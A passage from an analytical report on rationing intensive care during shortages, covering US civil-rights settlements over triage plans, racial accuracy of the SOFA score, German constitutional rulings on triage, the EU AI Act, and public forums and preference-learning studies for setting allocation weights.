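To address D's problem with the coma scale, OCR required "reasonable modifications" to the survival score so that it measured a patient's actual risk of death. OCR did not specify in the announcements how many points to take off, or how a triage team should establish the normal condition of a patient it had never met. Utah, the Texas bodies and Arizona also adopted protections against pressuring patients to refuse life-saving treatment.

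The table shows how the list of changes grew. Its entries come from OCR's announcements, except for Arizona's, which come from the Bazelon Center's *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). A dash means the announcement did not list the change.

| Change to the triage plan | Alabama, April 2020 | Pennsylvania, April 2020 | Tennessee, June 2020 | Utah, August 2020 | North Texas, January 2021 | Arizona, May 2021 |
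|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion or automatic penalty for a diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No judgments about quality of life | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| No use of long-term life expectancy | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No penalty for needing more resources | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustment of the survival score for existing disabilities | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
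| Protection of a patient's own ventilator | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No pressure to refuse treatment | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HHS lists judgments about quality of life among the things that no triage plan should use, so the dashes for quality of life do not mean that OCR allowed such judgments elsewhere.

The Texas complaint targeted guidelines from a regional council because the state had never adopted crisis standards, according to Justice in Aging (2020), an advocacy group for older people. The council oversees emergency services for 8 million people, or 30% of Texans. The American Hospital Association (2021) reported that OCR helped revise the plans of a second Texas region, North Carolina and the Indian Health Service at the same time.

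Caraccio and colleagues recount that New York had published ventilator guidelines in 2015, but Governor Andrew Cuomo said in 2020 that "there's no protocol". That April, the state gave hospitals and their staff broad immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by shortages. A patient who lost a ventilator might therefore have been unable to sue the hospital or point to a rule that the state would defend.

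The settlements have limited legal weight. OCR closed the Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah cases without finding anyone liable. It described the process in Utah as voluntary mediation, and no court ruled on whether the original criteria were illegal. But OCR reached such agreements under presidents of both parties. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021) reported that the Arizona agreement was OCR's tenth over disability discrimination in the pandemic, and that the first nine came under President Trump.

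A separate statute, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, covers age. According to HHS, a federally funded programme generally may not give someone lower priority because of age, even if age is only one of many factors. It may use age as a stand-in for another characteristic if it can prove that it needs to measure that characteristic, that age measures it reasonably well, and that measuring it directly for each person is impractical. A learned score that subtracts points for each year of age would have to pass the same test, and a survey showing that most people favour the young would not be enough.

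### Whether SOFA is equally accurate for Black and white patients

Disabled patients like D can get SOFA points for reasons unrelated to their present illness. Researchers suspected a similar problem for Black patients, partly because they tend to have higher creatinine than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. If the score overstates their risk of death, hospitals that use it for triage will turn away people who would have survived.

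The largest of these studies, by Miller and colleagues, used records from 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, covering 95,549 Black and white patients and 111,885 hospital stays. The median score was 4 in both groups. But in the top tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died in hospital, against 3.8% of white patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points in the top tiers of the New York and Maryland systems. It remained when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, and a difference by race remained in a further analysis that adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

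The kidney points were part of the explanation, because Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same kidney points. The opposite was true of the points for low platelet counts.

Miller and colleagues then estimated how many Black patients the rules would have wrongly turned away. They raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize death rates among those eligible for care in both groups. By that standard, if a severe shortage left beds only for the top tier, the Pennsylvania system would have wrongly turned away Black patients in 2,601 stays, or 15.6% of the total. In a mild shortage, the figure was 379 stays, which is 2.3% of the total but more than half of the 669 stays in which the rule would have refused a Black patient.

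The severe-shortage figure may be too high. Black patients in the study were almost eight years younger on average. A group with many very low-risk members can have a lower average death rate even if its members near the cut-off face the same risk as other patients there. In the unadjusted data, Black patients survived significantly more often at scores of 0 to 3 and 5, but not at 6 or 7, the scores the estimate depends on.

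The patients in that study had been in hospital years before Covid-19. Two studies of Covid patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals, with largely overlapping data from March to the summer of 2020, had less clear results. Tolchin and colleagues found that, among 2,320 patients, 20% of Black patients scored 6 or more within a day of admission, compared with 14% of white patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and insurance, the odds of such a score were 49% higher for Black patients. A cut-off at 6 would therefore have given lower priority to a larger share of Black patients than of white patients. That alone doesn't show the score was wrong, since a group that arrives sicker should score higher.

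Testing the accuracy of SOFA scores requires comparing them with deaths, as Roy and colleagues did for 2,554 patients. Black patients had higher scores than white patients, but 11% of them died in hospital, compared with 15% of white patients. The difference in deaths was not significant after adjustment for age, SOFA score and other factors. They concluded that hospitals should not use SOFA to decide who gets care.

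The study's figures only partly support that conclusion. Among patients who scored 6 or more, the ones a rule would turn away, Black and white patients had almost the same odds of dying. The estimate was imprecise, and the true odds for Black patients could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% lower to 64% higher than for white patients. In this sample, a rule using SOFA would have turned away more Black patients, but it is not clear that the score overstated their risk.

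Tolchin and colleagues cite research showing a more basic weakness in SOFA, which predicted deaths from Covid-related lung failure poorly, and less accurately than a patient's age did. A designer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have been tempted to add age to the score or replace SOFA with age, and would have run into the age discrimination rules.

Miller and colleagues suggest developing scores that predict equally well for both groups, which would correct an error of prediction. They also discuss reserving some intensive care places for people from disadvantaged areas. This would instead compensate for some communities' greater need for intensive care, and survival data cannot show how many places to reserve.

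### Saving lives, saving years and equal chances

The case for ranking patients by their chance of survival starts from the premise that every life counts equally. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and twenty patients who will die without one. Ten have an 80% chance of survival on a ventilator and ten have a 40% chance. Giving the ventilators to the first group would save eight people on average. A lottery among all twenty would give everyone the same chance of a ventilator but save six on average. People who did not know which group they would be in would also prefer the ranking, because it gives them a 40% chance of surviving, against 30% under the lottery.

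A written ranking can also be fairer than what hospitals would otherwise use. Tolchin and colleagues expect that without a standard rule, decisions would vary widely and treat people unequally. Roy and colleagues point out that first come, first served favours those who can get to a hospital easily. Supporters of saving the most lives need not defend exclusion by diagnosis. Pietrini and colleagues recount that Douglas White and Bernard Lo, who published an influential scoring framework in March 2020, called such exclusions "ethically flawed".

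Those who want to save the most years of life also argue that triage rules should consider how long patients would live, not just whether they would survive to discharge. If one patient would live for another forty years and the other for six months, a rule that ignores the difference gives no weight to almost forty years of someone's life. A related argument, known as "fair innings", is that older patients have already had the stages of life that a young patient would miss. On this view, since everybody is young once, favouring the young treats people equally over their whole lives.

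The disability-rights reply is strongest against the argument that everyone would agree to the ranking in advance. People with lifelong disabilities already know which group they are likely to be in. They would have to accept a lower chance of treatment so that others could have a higher one, and they have seldom had a part in drafting such rules. Zhu and colleagues report that doctors in Ontario were already using a draft triage protocol before the public learned of it from a news article.

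Poor health also results partly from how society has treated people. Disabled people have less education, work, housing and income on average, and many live in shared homes where the virus spread quickly. If a triage rule then counts their worse health against them, the same disadvantage harms them twice. Zhu and colleagues compare this to race, arguing that nobody would accept giving racial minorities less care because they had died of Covid at higher rates. They argue that justice may require giving disadvantaged people more, even if total benefit falls. They draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities theory, which holds that a just society must secure the basic conditions of a dignified life for everyone.

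According to the Bazelon Center, long-term predictions are also "fraught with speculation" and mistaken assumptions about disabled and older people. A ten-year prediction made in an emergency may never be checked, whereas doctors can find out within weeks whether a patient survived to discharge.

OCR's settlements took a position between the two sides. Hospitals could still rank patients by their chance of surviving until discharge or shortly afterwards, but could not consider longer-term survival. There are good reasons for this limit. Short-term survival shows whether the ventilator is likely to work, doctors can predict it better than long-term survival, and it leaves less room for opinions about disability.

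Under a strict version of this line, a hospital cannot prefer a patient with decades to live over one whom cancer will probably kill within the year. The line also does not satisfy critics who object to any ranking by short-term survival, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a more controversial question than the exclusions. A lottery among everyone who could benefit would satisfy many of those critics, but in the example above it would save two fewer lives for every twenty patients.

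### The 2024 federal rules and learned scores

HHS confirmed in 2022 guidance that civil rights laws covered state crisis standards, according to the Administration for Community Living, an HHS agency. In May 2024 HHS wrote more detailed requirements into two regulations.

The regulation under Section 504 explicitly covers the allocation and withdrawal of medical treatment in §84.56. This provision forbids hospitals to deny or limit care because of bias or stereotypes about a disability, or because they consider disabled lives less valuable or a burden on others. A hospital may still refuse a treatment that is not clinically appropriate for the particular patient, judged by current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The provision therefore doesn't ban the use of SOFA, and it doesn't ban every ranking by short-term survival.

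The provision on value assessment, §84.57, forbids hospitals and states from using a tool that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people a service or give them unequal access to it. It does not forbid every measure that gives a year in poor health a value below 1, as Oregon's 2024 law does.

The other regulation is under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which HHS defines as any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use variables measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

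The parts of the Section 504 regulation that matter for triage have survived a serious threat. Seventeen states sued in September 2024, and their challenge at first included the ban on discrimination in medical treatment, according to the National Health Law Program. AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the states dropped their claim that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional. Eight states left the case after HHS moved to exclude gender dysphoria, and others withdrew later. By late July 2026, only Texas, Florida and Alaska remained.

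The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Texas v. Becerra* describes the remaining states' complaint of January 2026 as "focused entirely on the integration mandate", although the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that they still wanted the court to overturn all the updated rules. In September 2026 the court struck down only the provisions on integrated settings. So §84.56 and §84.57 remain in force in late 2026 because the states stopped challenging them, not because a court upheld them.

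Lawsuits against the Section 1557 regulation have focused on gender identity, and the provision on decision tools had survived them as of the end of 2025. But HHS could still weaken or remove the provision, because it can rewrite its own regulations, as it did on gender dysphoria.

Both regulations would apply to a learned score that a hospital used to ration treatment. The Section 1557 definition plainly covers a reward model that ranks patients, whether its weights came from doctors, a committee or a survey. If a score learned from respondents' answers gave less weight to added years of life for patients who use wheelchairs, §84.57 would forbid the hospital to deny care on that basis.

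A score that counted every expected year of life at full value would be a harder case. It would not openly discount anyone's years, but it would still rank many disabled people lower. OCR refused to accept the use of long-term life expectancy in the triage settlements, and a challenger could argue that the general ban on discrimination also rules it out. No court has decided whether it does.

A challenge under §84.56 would raise another difficulty, because whether a refusal violates the provision depends partly on the reason for it. A hospital using a learned score could say that it had only applied the weights and held no belief about the value of disabled lives. HHS rejected a similar defence from Oregon in 1992, when it treated the state's survey as a source of prejudice even though the answers came from respondents.

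Discrimination may also be harder to discover in a fitted score. In 2020, advocates could read a plan, find "advanced neuromuscular disease" on a list of exclusions and file a complaint within days. A fitted score may contain no such phrase, and the disadvantage, like the two extra points for patient D, may appear only when someone runs pairs of similar patients through the formula. Outsiders can do that only if they have access to the formula.

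## Germany's constitutional rulings on triage

American officials settled the triage complaints by agreement, and no court ruled on who could write such rules or what they could contain. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on triage twice. In 2021 it ordered lawmakers to protect disabled people when intensive care runs short. In 2025 it struck down the statute that the federal parliament had passed in response, because the power to regulate triage belonged to Germany's sixteen states. Neither case involved a learned objective, but the second shows that a triage rule can be unconstitutional even if an elected parliament wrote it.

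### The 2021 order

Nine disabled people went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in June 2020, as Human Rights Watch (2022) reports. They complained that Germany had no triage law. In July 2020 the court rejected their request for an urgent order, because hospitals then faced no specific risk of running out of intensive care places. On 16 December 2021 it decided the main case in favour of eight of the nine. Its reasons appear in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021).

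The complainants feared guidelines that DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, had issued in March 2020 after consulting seven other professional associations. The guidelines had no legal force, but doctors widely used them. They recommended giving scarce places to the patients most likely to survive the acute illness if treated, and they listed other serious illnesses and "frailty" as signs of poor prospects. The complainants expected doctors to count their impairments as one of these signs.

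They also argued that doctors' associations were the wrong bodies to write the criteria, because only proceedings in parliament would let the people affected influence them and only a statute could give those people criteria that a court could check.

The court accepted the guidelines' main criterion, the likelihood of surviving the present illness, which in its view does not involve judging what anyone's life is worth. Ranking patients by how long they will live is different, because people whose disability shortens their life, or whose doctors wrongly assume that it does, would regularly come last. Hospitals would then be maximising years of life instead of trying to save the patient in front of them. American officials made the same distinction in their settlements, but the German court derived it from the constitution.

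The court objected that the guidelines left too much room for misreading. By November 2021 they expressly ruled out ranking patients by disability, but still did not make clear enough that other illnesses mattered only if they affected survival of the present one. DIVI itself had been inconsistent. In a press release of April 2020 it treated illnesses that shorten life expectancy as significant, but in July it said only survival of "THIS medical episode" counted.

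"Frailty" was a bigger problem. The guidelines did not define it, and they referred to a clinical scale that was developed for other purposes and took no account of disability. Someone who has always needed help with washing and dressing may look frail on such a scale despite being in stable health, much as patient D's cerebral palsy looked like organ failure on the coma scale. But the court did not object to scales as such, and noted that they can speed up urgent decisions and make them more consistent.

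### From a ban on discrimination to a duty to legislate

Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. That ban directly binds the state, but many hospitals are private, so the court had to explain why parliament was at fault for what doctors might do.

The court reasoned that Article 3(3) also obliges the state to protect disabled people from discrimination by others. Lawmakers normally have wide discretion over how to do this, but they must act when disabled people are especially vulnerable, for instance because their lives are at stake and they cannot protect themselves, as is the case in triage.

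The court then found evidence of a real risk, much of it in the doctors' own statements. The German Medical Association had told the court that triage decisions may involve "subjective elements", and DIVI had warned that hospitals would often decide ad hoc, without clear criteria. Other expert bodies reported that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life. Existing law offered little protection, because it was unclear whether the general equal treatment act covered triage and the doctors' professional oath was too vague. The court concluded that lawmakers had breached their duty by doing nothing specific about triage.

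The court left the choice of remedy to lawmakers. They could write criteria into law, require several people to make each decision, require written records, provide on-site support or improve training. Human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but the court held that this does not stop a legislature from setting criteria for allocating scarce treatment. The remedy had to be fast enough for intensive care and also protect other patients. The treating doctors would remain responsible for each patient's medical assessment.

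### Section 5c of the Infection Protection Act

The federal parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* summarizes the law and the later ruling. The section applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. Doctors could then consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. The section explicitly barred them from using disability, age or frailty.

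Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also had rules on records, supervision and notifying the authorities.

If doctors interpreted this narrow criterion as the court had interpreted the guidelines, they would give the ventilator to patient B from the first ventilator example, because B is more likely than A to survive with it. They would not consider that the ventilator improves A's chance of survival more, so the rule would not always save the most lives.

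Section 5c also banned taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, which German lawyers call *ex-post triage*. Suppose a hospital gives its last ventilator on Monday to a patient with a 20% chance of survival, and on Tuesday a patient with an 80% chance arrives. Under the ban, the first patient keeps the ventilator for as long as the treatment continues.

A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, argued that this ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. The argument has force because patients in a pandemic mostly arrive one after another. Doctors would compare survival chances only when two people needed the same free place at about the same time, and otherwise the order of arrival would decide. But the ban also protected every patient in intensive care, disabled or not, from being displaced by a later arrival.

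### The 2025 order

According to the German Disability Council's April 2026 paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 14 doctors challenged section 5c together with the doctors' union Marburger Bund. They argued that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their occupation.

The court decided on 23 September 2025 and published its order on 4 November. It rejected the argument from conscience because the doctors had described their intensive care work in general rather than a specific treatment decision. It accepted the argument from occupational freedom. Article 12(1) of the Basic Law protects a doctor's freedom to choose a suitable treatment and decide how to carry it out, and section 5c restricted that freedom by setting rules for how doctors choose among patients.

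A law may restrict occupational freedom if it meets all the constitution's requirements, including that the right legislature passed it. Under Article 70, the states have the power to legislate unless the Basic Law gives it to the federation. The court found nothing that gave the federation power over triage. The link to infectious disease was not enough because, as the Disability Council summarises the reasoning, section 5c dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and did not help to fight it.

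Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to strike down the section. The majority declared it void from the start. They found that the wrong legislature had passed it, so they did not examine whether its content was constitutional. The order therefore does not settle whether a law may make short-term survival the only criterion or ban ex-post triage.

The 2021 duty remains in force, as the Library of Congress notes. The order indirectly mentioned two ways to fulfil it. The states could pass their own versions of section 5c, or the federation could use its power over private contracts to add protection against discrimination to the agreement between doctor and patient. The federal parliament had expressly declined to use the second option when it wrote section 5c.

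A later post on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had found "the legislature" at fault in 2021, then ruled four years later that the federal legislature was not the one responsible. The complaint is fair, because the 2021 order never specified which legislature had to act, and the states thought it was the federal one. Berlin's government had told a member of the state parliament that only the federation could introduce a triage bill (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage*, 2025). If the court had settled the question in 2021, disabled patients might have gained a lasting law.

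### Reactions from doctors and disability organisations

Medical bodies welcomed the decision. The title of the statement from Bremen's medical chamber, the Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), stresses the value of doctors' freedom to choose treatments. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical chamber's journal, the Hessisches Ärzteblatt, went further and argued that no law can ever regulate triage, because each case needs a medical judgment combined with ethics, humanity and responsibility.

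The editorial's claim goes well beyond what the court decided. In 2021 the court said that a legislature may set triage criteria, and in 2025 it left the states free to do so. The editorial also treats choosing between patients as part of medicine, but only estimating their chances of survival is clearly a medical task. The Disability Council likewise argues that protection against discrimination lies outside doctors' professional competence, and that lawmakers must not leave it to medical associations or individual doctors.

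Germany's disability council called the ruling a fatal signal and feared that a patient's protection would now depend on where they lived (Deutscher Behindertenrat, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal*, 2025). Disability commissioners wanted the states to quickly adopt uniform rules, according to a paper from the office of Bavaria's commissioner (Behindertenbeauftragter Bayern, 2025). They stressed that the court had struck the law down only on formal grounds.

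In its April 2026 paper, the council wanted a new law to keep the ban on ex-post triage, forbid frailty scales and have hospitals appoint trained advocates for disabled patients in triage decisions. It also wanted disability organisations to have at least as large a part in drafting the law as medical associations.

One of the council's demands would rule out scores almost entirely. If several patients each have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, the council says, doctors must not compare those chances, because such comparisons carry a particular danger of discrimination. This is stricter than the court's 2021 order, which accepted the prospect of survival as a way to allocate scarce places. The council names no other way of choosing, such as a lottery, though a hospital with one bed and two such patients would still have to choose.

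### What the states have done

The states accepted that they now had the power to act but were slow to use it. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Green politician Catrin Wahlen (2025) asked Berlin's government about its plans. The government replied on 16 December 2025 that all sixteen states should have the same rules and that the states were still discussing how to proceed. It named no interim rules when asked which applied in Berlin, and said the city was not currently in a triage situation.

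The health ministers of the states discussed the matter in Hanover on 10 and 11 June 2026. The minutes of the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026) show that fourteen states sponsored a resolution and none voted against it. The states agreed that Germany needs a statute that protects disabled people from discrimination and gives doctors legal certainty. They decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the options open to them are compatible with basic rights and the court's rulings, or whether a federal law is needed after all. The opinion is also to include the minimum a law must cover and a proposed text.

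As of late 2026, that resolution was the states' latest recorded joint step. More than six months after the court published its ruling that the federation lacked the power, the states were still asking whether a federal law might be necessary. If intensive care ran short now, doctors would again have professional recommendations but no triage statute, the situation the court found unconstitutional in 2021.

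### What the rulings mean for a learned score

Few triage rules have had better democratic credentials than section 5c. An elected parliament passed it within a year of a court order and adopted a criterion that the court had already called permissible. It was still struck down because the power to legislate belonged to the states. A federal ministry would have had the same problem if it had asked a perfectly representative sample of Germans how to rank patients and ordered hospitals to apply the resulting weights, because information about what people think cannot transfer a power from the states to the federation.

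A parliament in a country without states would not face this obstacle, but every constitution has some rule about who may decide. In Germany that rule would also affect the design of the survey, since a state legislating for itself would have reason to ask its own residents. Each of the sixteen states could then end up with its own set of weights, and a patient's place in the queue would depend on their address, as the Disability Council fears.

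The duty to protect would limit the weights themselves. It covers discrimination by private parties, so a legislature could not avoid it by letting survey respondents or a software company set the weights. The complainants in 2021 also won by showing a risk, before any of them had been denied treatment because of a shortage. They could show this partly because DIVI had published its guidelines, evidence they would not have had if the formula had been secret.

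If a state re-enacted section 5c as it stood, a learned objective would have little left to decide, because the law would permit only one criterion. A legislature could usefully ask the public about the remaining value choices, such as how many weeks count as short-term, whether a 71% chance of survival is really different from 70%, and what to do about ties. It would have little room to add other criteria. In its 2021 order, the Constitutional Court left lawmakers free to choose how to protect disabled people, but it also said that disabled people would be sure of the treatment they need only if decisions rested solely on short-term survival. Weights for age or long-term life expectancy would therefore invite another challenge.

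How much power the score had over doctors would matter too. A hospital that showed doctors a score as one piece of advice would restrict their occupational freedom less than section 5c did. A mandatory score would restrict it at least as much and would need a valid law authorizing it. A score that decided cases with no doctor involved would be hard to reconcile with the court's 2021 statement that the treating doctors have final responsibility for medical assessments.

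### The EU AI Act

A German hospital using a learned score would also have to consider the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use, alongside systems that set priorities for ambulances and other emergency services. The phrase most obviously refers to triage in emergency departments, but it could well cover a system that ranks patients for intensive care.

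Software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system, so a points table like those in the American plans would probably not count. A model fitted to people's answers is more likely to count, although a very simple formula is arguable. Calling the score advisory would probably not exempt the model. The Act exempts some listed systems that have little influence on decisions, but not those that profile individuals, and ranking patients by their health data is profiling.

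Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that a person can override it. Public hospitals must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. These duties cover how people build and supervise a system, but do not determine which patients should come first or which legislature may decide that. A score could therefore meet all of them and still have no basis in valid German law.

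The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

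## Asking the public about ventilators: forums and preference learning

A legislature could learn the public's view on rationing ventilators in at least two ways. It could bring residents together to study and debate the problem, as researchers in Maryland did from 2012 to 2014, or it could ask people online to choose between pairs of options and have a computer estimate their priorities, as two American teams did in studies published in 2023. Officials learned participants' reasons from the forums, and some participants changed their minds, but the forums didn't produce exact weights for their priorities. The online studies did produce weights, without requiring anyone to defend a view to someone who disagreed.

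### The Maryland forums

A team led by Lee Daugherty Biddison, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, held 15 half-day forums across the state. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports that 324 people took part. Eight forums were for the general public and seven for people who worked in health care or disaster response. The team kept the two groups apart so that lay participants would not defer to the professionals.

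The organisers advertised in newspapers, on the radio and on Craigslist, and recruited through hospitals, colleges and religious institutions. Lay participants got a meal and a gift card worth $50 to $100. The team could not afford a random sample, and participants had to be willing to spend four or five hours on the subject. The lay participants were still fairly mixed by race and income, with 29% Black and 36% from households with incomes below $40,000, but 63% had a degree.

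Before the forum, participants received a document describing a severe flu pandemic, what ventilators can do, and six principles for choosing patients. At the forum, they sat in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator. They spent an hour discussing how to choose among patients and 45 minutes discussing whether doctors should ever take a ventilator from a patient who needs it and give it to another. Each table then put a question to a panel of experts, whom the organisers had told to stick to facts. Participants filled in a survey before and after the discussion.

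After the discussion, 71% of participants thought that hospitals should often or always favour patients likely to survive the current illness, and 56% said the same of patients likely to live longest afterwards. When asked which principle should come first, however, 38% chose the longest life and 31% chose survival of the current illness. The order reversed because 55% of the professionals put the longest life first. Lay participants still favoured survival of the current illness, by 35% to 29%. The overall result therefore depended on how many professionals the team had recruited.

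Views also differed by race. After adjustment for age, sex and location, Black participants had about a third of white participants' odds of wanting hospitals to often or always favour the patients expected to live longest. Their odds of favouring first come, first served were more than twice those of white participants.

By the end of the day, 63% were in favour of taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, 22% were against and 15% were unsure. Half of those who answered the question both times, 122 people, changed their answer. In *Getting Real*, Elson, Gwon and colleagues (2021) attribute the change to people recognising that reallocation would probably save more lives. That may be right, but Biddison and colleagues do not report how many people moved in each direction. They also had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion in between, and people's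 answers can shift with much less prompting. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney allocation, some participants changed their minds about which facts mattered when interviewers asked for their reasons.

The note-takers also recorded views that the survey had not asked for. Some lay participants expected that people without insurance would never get a ventilator, whatever the rule. Others wanted prisoners and undocumented immigrants to wait behind "more deserving" patients, or did not want Maryland's ventilators to go to people from West Virginia or Pennsylvania. Half a day of discussion evidently did not remove prejudice, but it did reveal it to the people drafting the rules, who could then decide what to do about it.

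### From forum findings to a points table

In early 2015, the team convened doctors, ethicists, public health lawyers and communication specialists to turn the findings into recommendations. The resulting proposal, the *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources*, appeared in August 2017. Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2017) write in it that public engagement is "insufficient" on its own to determine what ought to be done, because opinion varies between populations and over time. The table compares the participants' support for each principle with its role in the proposal.

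| Principle | Use often or always | Use first | Role in the 2017 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to survive the current illness | 71.1% | 31.2% | 1 to 4 points, based on SOFA |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 56.3% | 37.6% | 3 points if death is likely within a year |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 48.1% | 17.2% | Left out |
| Has lived through fewest stages of life | 29.5% | 3.2% | First tie-breaker, by age group |
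| First come, first served | 21.1% | 9.5% | Last tie-breaker if a lottery is impractical |
| Lottery | 4.2% | 1.4% | Preferred last tie-breaker |

The patient with the fewest points would get the ventilator. The experts included the lottery, although 82% of participants thought hospitals should rarely or never use it. They left out "value to others", the third most popular principle. According to Elson and colleagues, it conflicted with the bioethics literature, which generally opposes giving frontline workers priority through a triage score. Participants had also disagreed about whether the phrase meant people who could help during the pandemic or people who could help rebuild society afterwards.

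The experts also weakened the principle of favouring the longest life. They worried that counting every chronic illness would penalise poor people and people of colour, who tend to have more such illnesses, so they counted only conditions likely to kill within a year. A formula fitted to the pooled survey answers would probably have given long-term survival more weight, because most participants supported it. The proposal allowed reallocation only after each patient had been on a ventilator for a minimum trial period.

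These choices are defensible, but the experts made them. The forums supplied evidence, and nobody had promised the participants more than that. Elson and colleagues describe the community's consensus as "informative, not normative".

The proposal never gained official force. The Maryland Attorney General had advised in 2015 that a court would probably let the governor adopt ventilator criteria in a declared health emergency. When Covid-19 arrived, a group of large hospital systems turned the 2017 proposal into a working plan and shared drafts with the governor's office. The governor chose to hold the plan back until hospitals needed it. Elson and colleagues, who belonged to a working group of the state's hospital ethics committees, received a draft and were asked not to share it, though forum participants had stressed that everyone should know the rules in advance.

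### Choosing each question by computer

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Vossler, Blessenohl and Vayanos wanted to learn a person's priorities from only a few questions. They asked people to compare whole policies for allocating critical care beds instead of pairs of patients. They generated 25 policies at random, each ranking patients by age and days spent waiting, and used British data from the spring and summer of 2020 to simulate their results. For each policy, respondents saw the years of life saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups.

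The program assumes that a person scores a policy by multiplying each outcome by a weight and adding up the results. It starts with every possible set of weights and, after each answer, discards the sets that conflict with that answer, with some allowance for mistakes. It then recommends the policy with the best worst-case score, meaning the lowest score that any remaining set of weights would give it.

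A small example shows how the program picks its questions. Suppose there are only two outcomes, survival and equal access, and three policies:

Survival first: 0.9 for survival, 0.2 for equal access

Access first: 0.3 for survival, 0.8 for equal access

Mixed: 0.5 for both

The two weights add up to 1, but nobody yet knows how the respondent divides them. The guaranteed scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the program would recommend the mixed policy. If it asks the respondent to compare survival first with access first, the answer reveals which outcome has at least half the weight. The preferred policy then has a guaranteed score of 0.55. Either of the other two possible questions could produce an answer that leaves the guarantee at 0.5. The program therefore asks the first question. In symbols, it solves

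max over questions, min over answers, max over policies, min over weights of (weights × outcomes)

and repeats the calculation after every answer.

Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and kept 193 after removing careless or suspicious responses. Respondents earned $2.50 each and took 6.5 minutes on average. Of the 193, 82% were white, 3% were Black, 78% were under 40, and about half said they worked in health care. The reported age groups stop at 69, so this study of rationing by age seems to have had no respondents in the age groups with the most at stake.

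Each person answered ten questions chosen by the program and ten chosen at random, in two blocks whose order varied. The last question asked them to choose between two policies, one recommended from each set of answers. Of the 155 people with a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the program's questions and 61 chose the other, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

The result shows that well-chosen questions generally led to better recommendations than random ones, although ten random questions did better for 39% of those with a preference. The researchers did not hold back any answers for testing, so the result does not show how well the fitted weights predict a person's other choices. They also do not claim that the recommended policy was anyone's favourite among the 25.

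The study also does not produce a public decision. The program makes a separate recommendation for each person, and 128 of the 193 people gave a unique sequence of answers. A hospital would still need a rule for combining the recommendations. Johnston and colleagues suggest treating a recommendation as a starting point for further work, partly because people tend to trust a computer's proposals too readily.

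### Priorities that depend on who has already been treated

The 25 policies and the ventilator score in this report's first example both assume that a person's weights stay fixed. But priorities can change during a crisis. After a hurricane hit New Orleans, staff at Memorial Medical Center could not evacuate everyone, and over several days they shifted from prioritizing the most vulnerable patients to prioritizing those with the most to gain. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Local Justice and Machine Learning* to argue that a learned objective should take account of earlier allocations and their likely effects.

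They asked 33 Mechanical Turk workers to imagine an epidemic with a limited supply of a cure. In each of 20 questions, respondents compared two plans for distributing the cure over three phases. Both plans started from the same situation, and respondents saw how many people in each of six groups would be cured, die or remain at risk. The groups, which could overlap, were the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public health advice, military personnel and essential workers. Respondents also had to explain each choice in writing.

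The usual reward function multiplies the share of each group already cured by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If caregivers have a weight of 3 and the elderly a weight of 2, curing another 10% of caregivers always adds 0.3 and curing another 10% of the elderly adds 0.2. So caregivers come first until all of them are cured, however many elderly people are still waiting.

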